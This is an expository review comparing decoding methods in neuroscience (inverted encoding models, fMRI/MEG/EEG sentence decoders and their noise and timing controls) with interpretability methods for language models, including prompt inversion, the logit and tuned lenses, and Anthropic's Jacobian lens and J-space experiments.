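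Sprague, Adam and colleagues (2018), in *Inverted Encoding Models Assay Population-Level Stimulus Representations, Not Single-Unit Neural Tuning*, argued that the curves can't reveal the tuning of single neurons but do describe how a whole population represents a stimulus. Gardner and Liu (2019), in *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus*, reject the second claim as well. Suppose another analyst imagines different detectors, whose responses are $CA$ for some invertible matrix $A$. Regression then returns the weights $A^{-1}\hat{W}$, and the predicted recordings are

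$$(CA)(A^{-1}\hat{W}) = C\hat{W}$$

which are exactly the same as before. No test of fit can favour one set of detectors over the other, even on held-out data. But putting the new weights into the inversion formula gives

$$B\hat{W}^\top (A^{-1})^\top \big(A^{-1}\hat{W}\hat{W}^\top (A^{-1})^\top\big)^{-1} = B\hat{W}^\top(\hat{W}\hat{W}^\top)^{-1}A = \hat{C}A$$

so the curve changes along with the detectors. Take three detectors tuned to 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and a trial on which the first analyst's curve is $(0, 1, 0)$, with a single peak at 60 degrees. If the second analyst's detectors correspond to

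$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

the curve for the same trial is $(1, 0, 1)$, with a dip where the peak was.

Gardner and Liu showed the effect in a simulation of 100 voxels of neurons with ordinary single-peaked tuning. Detectors with two peaks produced curves with two peaks when the noise was low and one peak when it was high. Someone comparing the two conditions might conclude that the brain had changed its code, although only the noise was different. Gardner and Liu recommend estimating the probability of each orientation given the recording, with an explicit model of the noise. In their simulation, this always gave a single peak at the true orientation, even with the two-peaked detectors.

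Sprague, Boynton and Serences (2019) reply in *The Importance of Considering Model Choices When Interpreting Results in Computational Neuroimaging*. They accept the algebra but deny that it makes the results arbitrary, because the data determine the curve uniquely once the analyst has chosen and reported the detectors. They add that most studies compare curves between conditions. If both conditions use the same detectors and weights, changing the detectors turns the difference between the curves from $\hat{C}_1 - \hat{C}_2$ into $(\hat{C}_1 - \hat{C}_2)A$, which can't be zero unless the original difference was. In their simulation, neurons responded 1.8 times as strongly in one condition as in the other, and the curves were larger in the stronger condition with either kind of detector.

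This reply works for whether two conditions differ, but less well for how they differ. If a second condition gives the wider curve $(0.5, 1, 0.5)$ with the first analyst's detectors, it gives $(1.5, 1, 1.5)$ with the second's. Both analysts would find a change from the first condition, but only the first would describe it as a broader peak. Noise also affects the width of the curve, so the people in Postle's example who had sharper curves and better recall may have had more precise memories, or just cleaner recordings. The reversal that Wan and colleagues found doesn't depend on the choice of detectors, since a curve that turns upside down with one set does so with every set.

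Keeping the weights fixed is important because researchers who fit a new model for each condition can't tell whether the brain activity or the model changed. Sprague and colleagues recommend estimating the weights from a separate task. *Attention Modulates Stimulus Representations in Neural Feature Dimension Maps* does this, fitting its model to a task that maps locations on the screen and applying it to a different task that varies attention.

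### Comparing distances instead of features

Representational similarity analysis avoids having to fit weights from features to voxels. Researchers record the system's response to each of $n$ inputs and calculate how far apart every pair of responses is, often as

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \operatorname{corr}(s_i, s_j)$$

They then calculate a second set of distances from a hypothesis about the inputs and test whether the two sets agree, usually by correlating their ranks. Suppose four prompts mention Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles and San Diego, in that order, and the distances between a language model's activations are

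$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.2 & 0.9 & 0.8 \\ 0.2 & 0 & 0.8 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 0.8 & 0 & 0.3 \\ 0.8 & 0.9 & 0.3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two Texan cities are close together, and so are the two Californian ones, as we'd expect if the activations were organised by US state. The matrix has a row for each input rather than for each voxel or activation, so researchers can also compare a brain directly with a language model, as long as both received the same inputs.

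Agreement between two matrices has the same weakness as a successful encoding model, since different hypotheses can predict similar distances. Dallas is also much closer to Houston on the map than to Los Angeles, so activations organised by geography would give nearly the same result. To separate the two hypotheses, a researcher would have to choose inputs for which they predict different distances, such as El Paso, which is in Texas but nearer to San Diego than to Houston.

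The analyst's choices also affect the distances. Rotating all the activations leaves the straight-line distances between them unchanged, but stretching one direction makes differences along it count for more. Researchers also need responses to inputs from across the whole range of interest to build the matrix. Sprague and colleagues point out that a single trial can't provide these, so the method can describe how a person's memories of different orientations relate to one another but can't read out the orientation the person is remembering now.

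### Labelling a feature by its inputs

Researchers who study language models also use inputs to interpret individual neurons, or the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds. They run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages that most activate a neuron or direction, and label it according to what those passages have in common. In 2023, OpenAI researchers automated this for neurons of GPT-2 by having another language model write the labels. Each label is in effect an encoding model written in words, because a language model uses it to predict how active the neuron will be at each token of new text. The label is scored by how closely these predictions match the real activations.

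According to Šekrst and Geld, the OpenAI researchers acknowledged that this score can't distinguish a label that captures what a feature does from one that captures something correlated with it. Suppose a feature responds to any sum in dollars, but the text comes from financial news, where most sums are company earnings. The label "company earnings" could easily look right. If the feature is active on 100 of 1,000 tokens and the label predicts 100 active tokens, 95 of them correctly, the correlation is 0.94, but the label would fail on text about house prices.

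More varied text would expose that mistake. But even a label that predicts the feature's activity on all text describes only what activates the feature, not how it affects the model's later computation.

### Recovering the whole prompt

Researchers can sometimes recover a language model's exact input from its internal state. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions about the architecture, a model with randomly initialized weights has zero probability of producing the same activation at the last token for two different prompts. Training by gradient descent preserves this property. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them, but the researchers found no two prompts with the same activation in billions of comparisons across six language models.

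A researcher can recover the text one token at a time, because the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The researcher tries every token in the vocabulary as the first one, runs the model on each, and keeps the token whose activation matches the recorded one, then repeats this for each later position. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a ten-token prompt takes at most 500,000 attempts, compared with about $10^{47}$ for testing every possible prompt. This is Kay and colleagues' method with a perfect encoding model, since the researcher can run the language model itself to see what activation each candidate produces. Neuroscientists can't do this with a brain, because they can't return it to its earlier state and try another input.

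But recovering the prompt reveals very little about how the model processes it. The proof also applies to an untrained model with random weights. Such a model can't answer a question about the capital of Texas, yet its activations determine the question as precisely as a trained model's do.

Neuroscientists call a version of this problem "decoding from the retina". Ivanova and colleagues explain that a powerful enough decoder might identify objects from retinal activity, but that wouldn't mean the retina recognises objects. Likewise, if the prompt can be recovered from every layer of a language model, a powerful enough decoder could infer "Texas" from any layer, whether or not the model had inferred it.

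Researchers often use only linear decoders to test whether the rest of a system could easily use some information, assuming that later stages can do at least linear decoding. Ivanova and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation but not a general solution, since most computation between the layers of a language model is nonlinear.

Recovering the prompt also can't show whether a model reached Austin by way of Texas or by associating Dallas with Austin directly, because the prompt is the same in both cases.

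## Decoding sentences from brain recordings

A sentence decoder has to build candidate sentences as it goes. Kay and colleagues could compare a recording with every photograph on their list, but no one can list every sentence a person might hear or want to say. EEG, MEG and fMRI are also so noisy that many candidates fit a recording about equally well, so researchers add a language model to favour the more plausible ones. This makes the output more fluent but makes it harder to tell how much of a sentence came from the brain recording.

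### The recording and the prior

With $x$ for the recording and $y$ for a candidate sentence, the decoder combines two terms:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

The first term, $P(x \mid y)$, measures how well the sentence fits the brain data. The second term, the prior, is the probability that a language model assigns to the sentence without any brain data.

Suppose sentence A is "the nurse hid the keys" and sentence B is "the nurse has the keys". The recording is twice as probable if the person has A in mind, but the language model gives B ten times the probability of A. Then

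$$\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = \frac{2}{1} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{5}$$

The decoder outputs B at 5 to 1, although the brain data favoured A. If the prior accurately describes what this person tends to say, B is still the better guess and will be right five times in six. But someone who sees only the output could take it as evidence from the brain that the nurse has the keys. The prior is also least helpful when a person has something unusual in mind.

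Better data can outweigh the prior. Four independent recordings that each favour A by 2 to 1 together favour it by 16 to 1, so the decoder would output A at 1.6 to 1. Researchers can also give the prior a weight $\lambda$ and rank sentences by

$$S(y) = \log P(x \mid y) + \lambda \log P(y)$$

which raises the prior odds to the power $\lambda$. In the example, the decoder switches to A once $\lambda$ falls below about 0.3, because $10^{0.3}$ is about 2. Researchers usually choose the weight that works best on a set of practice sentences, so it partly depends on how predictable those sentences are.

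### Stories from fMRI

Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) decoded continuous language from fMRI recordings of three people, who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories in the scanner. The researchers fitted an encoding model that predicts the brain's response from the meaning of the words. To decode a new recording, the decoder uses a language model to propose ways to continue the text so far, predicts the brain's response to each with the encoding model, and keeps the candidates whose predicted responses best match the recording. The decoder can't output a continuation that the language model never proposes, however well it would have matched.

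The decoder paraphrases more than it transcribes. When one person heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", it produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". By a strict count, it got 92 to 94% of words wrong, according to *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* (The Decoder), which gives the figure for comparison with newer work. One reason is that the blood signal is slow, so every word within several seconds affects each fMRI image, as *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) explains.

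The same decoder worked to some extent without speech. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, the researchers could identify which of five short stories a person was imagining, and the decoder also gave general descriptions of events in silent films. Picking one story out of five is much easier than transcribing it, but the film result suggests that the decoder uses information about meaning as well as sound. The researchers could recover most of the word sequences decoded from the whole brain using activity in either the prefrontal cortex alone or an area where the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes meet.

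Tang and colleagues found that training and using the decoder both required the person's cooperation. Decoders trained on other people's data performed barely above chance. People could also defeat a decoder trained on their own data by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story while they listened. These results don't show that every future method will need cooperation.

### Typed sentences from EEG and MEG

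Brain2Qwerty, a decoder built by researchers at Meta and several partner institutions, uses brain recordings to decode sentences that people are typing. Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*. They recorded EEG or MEG from 35 skilled typists who saw each Spanish sentence one word at a time, waited 1.5 seconds, then typed it from memory without seeing the letters. The sentences were five to eight words long, according to *DECOMEG*, BCBL's page for the public dataset.

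For each keystroke, the decoder receives half a second of brain activity, from 0.2 seconds before the key press to 0.3 seconds after it. A convolutional network, which detects local patterns in the signal, processes each window separately. A transformer then refines the network's output using the rest of the sentence. Finally, a character model trained on Spanish Wikipedia predicts each letter from the preceding ones, and the decoder adds this prediction, with a weight of 5, to its score.

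The character error rate is the smallest number of single-letter edits needed to turn the output into the correct sentence, divided by the sentence's length. The 2025 preprint reports 32% for MEG and 67% for EEG. According to The Decoder, the version published in *Nature Neuroscience* in June 2026 lowers these to 29% and 65%. In the preprint, the MEG error rate ranged from 19% for the best participant to 45% for the worst.

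*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) presents version 2 of a sentence decoder. Nine people each spent ten hours in an MEG scanner and together typed about 22,000 sentences. The first version needed the exact time of each keystroke, but version 2 works from the continuous recording. According to *Text Without Typing*, one network turns the recording into characters, a second groups these into words, and a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen3-4B produces the final sentence.

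Version 2 gets 39% of words wrong on average and 22% for the best participant. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) describes it as capable of decoding in real time, while The Decoder says that this capability is still missing. Its error rates at each stage show what the language model contributes:

| Output | Word errors | Character errors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw decoder | 55% | 28% |
| With version 1's letter-sequence model | 43% | 26% |
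| With the fine-tuned language model | 39% | 31% |

The language model makes fewer word errors than the raw decoder but more character errors. For example, the raw decoder might get one letter wrong in every word of two sentences, each with seven words and 33 characters. All 14 words would be wrong, but only 14 of the 66 characters, or 21%. The language model might then correct the first sentence completely but replace the second with a fluent, unrelated one that gets all seven words and 25 characters wrong. Word errors would fall from 100% to 50%, while character errors would rise from 21% to 38%.

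Real outputs contain replacements of this kind. For the participant with the highest error rate, the target was "cars are not allowed on this road" and the decoder produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". Only "not" is correct. This is confabulation, a fluent output that the internal state doesn't support, and it can also occur when a language model translates activations into text. The raw decoder's mistakes are easier to recognise because they tend to produce misspelled words. A user who needs to communicate may still prefer version 2, but the raw output is better evidence of what was in the recording.

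Even the raw decoder has a prior, because its networks learn from text as well as from brain signals. In one of Lévy and colleagues' examples, the convolutional network alone produced "LAS TANGPAS RE UDNNDL SLINDIIS" for a sentence about theories reducing numbers. The transformer turned this into "LAS GEOOLAS REDICEN LOS NUMEIOS", which is much closer to Spanish, before the separate language model was applied.

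### What a typing decoder reads

Brain2Qwerty's mistakes suggest that it mainly decodes the movements of typing. Lévy and colleagues found that it tended to confuse letters that are close together on the keyboard ($r = 0.73$ between distance and confusion). When they clustered the convolutional network's internal vectors into two groups without using the letter labels, the groups matched the left-hand and right-hand keys. A linear decoder also identified which hand was typing 74% of the time with MEG, and was most accurate 40 milliseconds after the key press.

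Lévy and colleagues also suggest, based on typing errors, that higher-level cognitive factors play a part. Without the final language model, the decoder got 38% of correctly typed letters wrong and 65% of mistyped ones. But they scored it against the letter people should have typed, so a decoder that read only finger movements would also do badly when the finger went to another key. The difference is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond movement.

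One typist produced "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", and Brain2Qwerty gave the intended "EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS" ("the benefit outweighs the risks"). Lévy and colleagues credit the language model with the correction. But every wrong letter is one key to the left of the correct one, so the typist's right hand had probably started in the wrong place. The fingers would then have made almost the same movements as for the correct sentence, which may be a simpler explanation than the decoder reading the typist's intention or the language model correcting the text.

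The recordings seem to contain information about more than movement. Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025), in *From Thought to Action*, studied the same typists and found that activity related to the context, the word and the syllable rose and fell in turn before each word. Brain2Qwerty may use some of this information, but its success doesn't show that it does, let alone that it could decode a sentence from someone who was only thinking.

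Lévy and colleagues say their method doesn't yet suit patients who can't type at all, because training requires knowing which key a person pressed and when. Implants partly address this problem. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) reports that two people with paralysed limbs could type by attempting to move their fingers, one of them at up to 22 words per minute. So the brain activity for typing can survive when the movement is impossible, but electrodes inside the cortex pick it up much more clearly than MEG would.

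### Inner speech and remembered scenes

In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) came closer to reading silent thought. They recorded from electrodes implanted in the motor cortex of four people with paralysis. When people imagined saying sentences they had been given, a decoder that used a language model got 14 to 33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary and 26 to 54% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

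Brain activity during inner speech closely resembled activity when people tried to speak aloud, so this decoder also relies on the brain's preparation for movement. It would have a good chance of detecting "Texas" if someone silently said the word while working out the capital, but it might find nothing if they reached the answer without words. Kunz and colleagues could also decode some of what people said to themselves during tasks where they weren't told to use inner speech, such as remembering a sequence or counting shapes. They showed that a decoder could guard against unwanted reading by staying off until the user imagined a particular phrase, which it detected more than 98% of the time.

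Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, used fMRI to describe scenes instead of inner words. He fitted linear decoders to predict, from brain activity, the features a language model computes from a video's caption. To describe a new recording, the method uses a second language model to edit a text repeatedly, keeping the edits that bring the text's features closer to those decoded from the brain. With six participants, the descriptions identified the watched video from among 100 about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. For videos recalled from memory, the best participants reached nearly 40%.

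The method still worked without data from the brain's language areas. This suggests that the brain data supplied information about the scene and the language models supplied the wording, so a caption isn't a transcript of inner speech. The method also needs hours of scanning per person, and it was tested on recall of particular videos, which is much easier to check than free-ranging thought. A detail in a caption could come from the brain data or from what usually appears in similar scenes. Identification scores can't distinguish these sources, because a caption can be accurate enough to identify the right video and still contain invented details.

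### Replacing the brain data with noise

Replacing the recording with noise is a direct way to measure how much a decoder relies on the prior. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, using a well-known system for translating EEG into text and recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. They trained the system on either EEG or random numbers, then tested each version on both.

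They scored the output partly with BLEU-1, which is roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the correct sentence. The system scored 39.3 with EEG throughout and 39.7 with noise throughout. These scores depended on teacher forcing, which gives the decoder the correct previous words before it predicts the next one. When the decoder had to continue from its own output, the scores fell to 13.7 with EEG and 14.2 with noise, and many of its sentences began with "He was" regardless of what people had been reading. A version built on another language model, T5, scored about one point higher with EEG than with noise, but a difference that small is poor evidence that it was decoding sentences from EEG.

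*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several other leading systems also need teacher forcing to produce anything worth scoring. *Brain-CLIPLM* reports a more positive result on the same reading data. It decodes keywords from the EEG, has a language model build a sentence around them, and finds information about individual sentences that the language model's prior can't explain. Keywords are a more realistic target than full sentences. But the standard features for this dataset come from EEG recorded while the eyes rested on each word, so eye movements and reading times could also reveal something about the word.

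Timing had this effect in a decoder for MEG. d'Ascoli and colleagues cut a three-second window from the recording at the start of each word someone heard, then gave a network all the windows in a sentence at once. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, point out that neighbouring windows overlap, so a network can line up the shared part and work out the time between the two words. Since "the" takes less time to say than "yesterday", this time helps narrow down the first word without any information from the brain.

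Jayalath and Parker Jones tested the network on the 50 most frequent words, where chance is 2%. They compared real MEG with a continuous synthetic signal cut at the same word times:

| Input | Word timing available | Word timing removed |
|---|---|---|
| Real MEG | 22.3% | 9.5% |
| Synthetic signal | 22.0% | 5.8% |

Timing could therefore explain almost all of the benefit of decoding a sentence's words together. The recordings still contain some information about the words, because the network scored 9.5% when it processed each window separately.

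The ordinary noise test would have missed this problem. Fresh noise in every window removes the overlap, so accuracy drops to 5.8% and the original decoder appears to be using brain activity. Shuffling the labels, which here means pairing each recording with the wrong sentence, would probably have missed it too. Shuffling shows how well a decoder can score just by producing common words, but it breaks the words' link to timing as well as to brain activity. A control has to remove the information from brain activity while preserving every other source of information the decoder could use.

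Brain2Qwerty's first version might have a similar weakness, because its half-second windows overlap at normal typing speeds and its transformer processes a whole sentence at once. But timing can't explain all of its success. When Lévy and colleagues tested the convolutional network alone, which processes only one window at a time, it misidentified 52% of correctly typed letters, compared with about 86% for always guessing the most common character. Version 2 doesn't receive keystroke times.

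Removing the timing shortcut also made the language model more useful. Jayalath and Parker Jones decoded each word separately, then used a language model to choose among sentences built from a 92-word vocabulary. The word error rate was 65.6% with one recording of each word and 36.6% with five. The decoder still needed the number of words and each word's start time as input.

### New sentences and new kinds of image

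Brain2Qwerty's typists shared a set of 128 sentences, so a decoder that had seen one in training could recognise it in another person's data from a few letters and fill in the rest. Lévy and colleagues therefore tested on held-out sentences, keeping each sentence and any that closely resembled it entirely in either the training or the test data. The decoder could still produce words that weren't in its training data, but with a character error rate of 68%. Held-out sentences don't replace a noise test, because Jo and colleagues also tested on new sentences and the system they tested did just as well with noise.

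Reconstructing images from brain activity raises a similar problem. Some of the most striking reconstructions come from methods that decode a rough description from fMRI and pass it to an image generator, which acts as the prior. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues found in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* that such methods did much worse on a dataset whose test images came from categories absent from training. In the dataset behind the original results, the test images fell into the same few clusters as the training images. A decoder could therefore do well by identifying the cluster and leaving the generator to supply a convincing picture of that kind of scene.

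## Reading a language model's state as a list of words

A language model's output matrix maps the vectors from its last layer to words. Researchers can also apply this matrix to vectors from earlier layers. They use the term "lens" for any method that turns an intermediate activation into scores over the vocabulary. A lens doesn't need labelled examples, and because it only returns a ranked list of tokens, it doesn't need a second language model to make its output fluent, as the sentence decoders for brain recordings do.

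### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest method, the logit lens, sends an activation straight to the output:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output, $W_U$ is the output matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

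The logit lens works fairly well in late layers, where the remaining layers add little. Earlier layers may store a concept along a different direction from the one the output matrix reads. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the output matrix reads "spider" from the first and "been" from the second. If an early layer stores spider in the second number, the logit lens decodes the activation $(0, 1)$ as "been", even if later layers would move that number to the first position.

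*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, shows the problem in Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens gave words such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers shown. "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

The tuned lens is meant to correct for the change of direction between layers. Researchers train a linear map for each layer so that its result matches the model's final output. But this training favors maps that skip intermediate steps. If "Texas" in an activation usually leads to "Austin" in the output, the best map turns "Texas" into "Austin", and the lens no longer shows the intermediate step.

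### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It also uses one linear map per layer, but the map comes from measuring how the model responds to small changes. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Each entry here gives the change in one number of the final residual stream for a slight change in one number at layer $\ell$:

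$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts of ordinary text, every position $t$ in them, and every position $t'$ from there onwards. The lens is then

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. In the two-number example, $J_\ell$ would swap the numbers, turning $(0,1)$ into $(1,0)$, and the lens would output "spider". On the Gemma prompt, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, after which "legs" and "claws" ranked above it.

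To see why the average matters, suppose an activation contains Texas at strength $s$, which is 1 at the 1% of positions where the text is about Texas and 0 everywhere else. The later layers carry Texas forward unchanged and add Austin at strength $\max(0, 2s-1)$, which is 1 when Texas is present and 0 when it isn't. A straight line fitted to these values predicts Austin from Texas perfectly, with a slope of 1, so a fitted map gives Austin wherever there is Texas.

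A derivative measures the effect of a small change instead. Where Texas is absent, adding a little of it produces no Austin, so the derivative for Austin is 0. Where Texas is present, the derivative is 2. The average over all positions is 0.02 for Austin and 1 for Texas, so the J-lens shows Texas. A Jacobian taken from the Dallas prompt alone would give 2 for Austin and 1 for Texas, because the model is about to output "Austin" in that prompt. Averaging over unrelated text mostly removes effects that depend on the current context. What remains is closer to what the model could output in a suitable context.

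Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives a similar explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of three invited commentaries that Anthropic published. He also explains why the average includes later positions. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", before the word would make sense as the next output. Versions of the lens that leave out later positions did only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's quantitative comparison.

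### The J-space

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction $v_i$ at each layer, given by a row of $W_U J_\ell$. Gurnee and colleagues approximate an activation as a sum of a few of these directions:

$$h_\ell \approx \sum_i c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad \text{at most } k \text{ of the } c_i \text{ nonzero}$$

The J-space is the set of all vectors that such a sum can produce exactly, usually with $k$ no larger than 25. Without the limit on $k$, the J-space could include every possible activation, because there are more tokens than dimensions and their directions may span the whole activation space. The J-space isn't a vector space, since adding two sums of 25 different words gives a sum of 50, which is more than the limit allows.

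The decomposition resembles that of a sparse autoencoder, but the dictionary comes from the vocabulary, so every direction has a name from the start. The J-space part typically explains less than 10% of the variance in activations. Most of the tests of whether that small part does anything special use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Report and deliberate control

In the first test, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens, and the model said "Soccer". To check whether this direction affected the answer, they exchanged it for another. With $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ for the directions of the two words, they computed

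$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, which finds how much of each direction $h$ contains, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length one, an activation with 3 units of "Soccer" and 0.5 of "Rugby" ends up with 0.5 and 3, and everything perpendicular to both stays the same. After this swap, the model said it had thought of rugby.

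The J-lens selects directions by their effect on words, so some link to verbal report was guaranteed. A better test is whether the rest of a concept's vector can also change what the model reports. The researchers obtained a vector for each concept by asking the model to talk about it and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a J-space component, with 6 to 7% of its variance, and a remainder, then rescaled the two so that each intervention had the same strength. Swapping the J-space component put the new item among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder.

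The model could also report a concept it hadn't chosen. The researchers told it that someone might have injected a thought into its activations. Then, while it read the question, they added the direction for a word such as "lightning". Across 100 concepts, the model named the injected one in most trials. It didn't say "lightning" earlier in its reply, so the direction didn't make it say the word at every opportunity.

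To test deliberate control, the researchers asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" ranked first in the lens's output partway through the word "crookedly", although the copied text never mentioned fruit. When they instead asked the model to evaluate $3^2 - 2$ while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

Telling the model to ignore a concept made it appear less often than telling the model to think about it, but more often than giving no instruction. Similarly, people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. However, just mentioning a concept could make it appear in the lens almost as reliably as asking the model to focus on it. Priming may therefore explain much of the fruit result. The arithmetic result is more convincing because neither "nine" nor "seven" was in the prompt.

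### Silent steps of reasoning

The tests closest to the Dallas question use prompts that need an unstated intermediate result. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing spider with ant changed the answer from 8 to 6. A larger test used 50 two-step factual prompts and replaced each intermediate result with a random one from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

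A successful swap doesn't by itself show that the model took two steps. The direction for "spider" might already include part of the direction for "8", so exchanging it for "ant" would also swap in part of the direction for "6". Similarly, Nanda raises the possibility that the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus a general direction for "capital city". A model could then work out "something French" and "a capital" in parallel and add them, without first identifying the country.

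The depth at which a swap takes effect helps to separate these explanations. If swapping the intermediate worked only because the intermediate contained part of the answer, it should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answer itself. In Sonnet 4.5, it took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Nanda accepts this as evidence against both alternatives.

The researchers also built a vector for each intermediate without using the J-lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied it in different ways. They split these vectors as before and tested them on 90 prompts. Here the J-space component contained 10 to 15% of the variance. The results line up with those for verbal report:

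| Part swapped | Verbal report: new item in top five | Two-step reasoning: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space contents held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. When the researchers prevented that, the remainder's effect nearly vanished.

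Some problems need more than one silent step. For $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers, the order the calculation requires. The lens also revealed planning in verse. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens on Sonnet 4.5 showed the planned rhyme, "fight", at the start of the next line. Swapping it for "light" changed the line's ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

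### Reuse across tasks

If the model represents France in a general format, one edit should affect its answers to every question about France. Swapping France for China in the model's state changed its answers for the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, uses this example to argue that different computations read from one shared representation.

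The full test covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and its results were less uniform. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words, and failures were concentrated in trials where the original concept had been weak in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the ones for number words. Either way, the results support reuse for some concepts more than they support a single format for all concepts.

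### What survives without the J-space

The next experiments tested which tasks depend on these directions. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage with a question, and replaced the Spanish direction with the French one in the activations at the question. The model then identified the language as French, and its example of a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence didn't show whether a task depended on the Spanish direction.

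The swap left the passage's tokens untouched, so the model could still have used them to continue in Spanish. A second experiment avoids this problem by intervening at every position. Models keep track of line length when they continue text with regular line breaks. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the break. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently tracked the count in both cases, but the count appeared in the J-space only when the model had to report it or compute something else with it.

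In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each position across a range of layers, sparing words the model was likely to say next. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given passage were almost unaffected. Performance on summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets fell below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems dropped much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the written text then contained the intermediate results.

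Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. But the tasks the model could still do well mostly let it choose from options or copy from the prompt, while those it did worse on required it to produce new content. Performance also fell on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual recall, although its questions often need only one step. Removing word directions may therefore impair generation in general as well as reasoning. The targeted swaps are better evidence for the division, since they change one piece of content and leave the rest intact.

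### Capacity and layers

The capacity of the J-space depends on what counts as an item. The researchers added word directions to the decomposition until another one helped no more than a random direction would. They typically reached about 25 words at a given position and layer, far more than the estimate of four items for human working memory, but many of these words overlap in meaning. For example, after the model read only "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean".

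Lists of words gave a smaller number. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read ranked in the top 25 at some layer of the relevant range, but only one or two did at any single layer. When all 80 words came from one category, nearly all of them appeared within the first few items, before the model had read most of them, so it was evidently representing the category. When the list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words. The model can still retrieve such words from earlier positions through attention.

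The J-space also works this way only in part of the model, from about 38 to 92 on a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last. In later layers, the lens mostly shows the next token. The lists from earlier layers are noisy, and the researchers can't say whether those layers lack such contents or the lens fails to read them.

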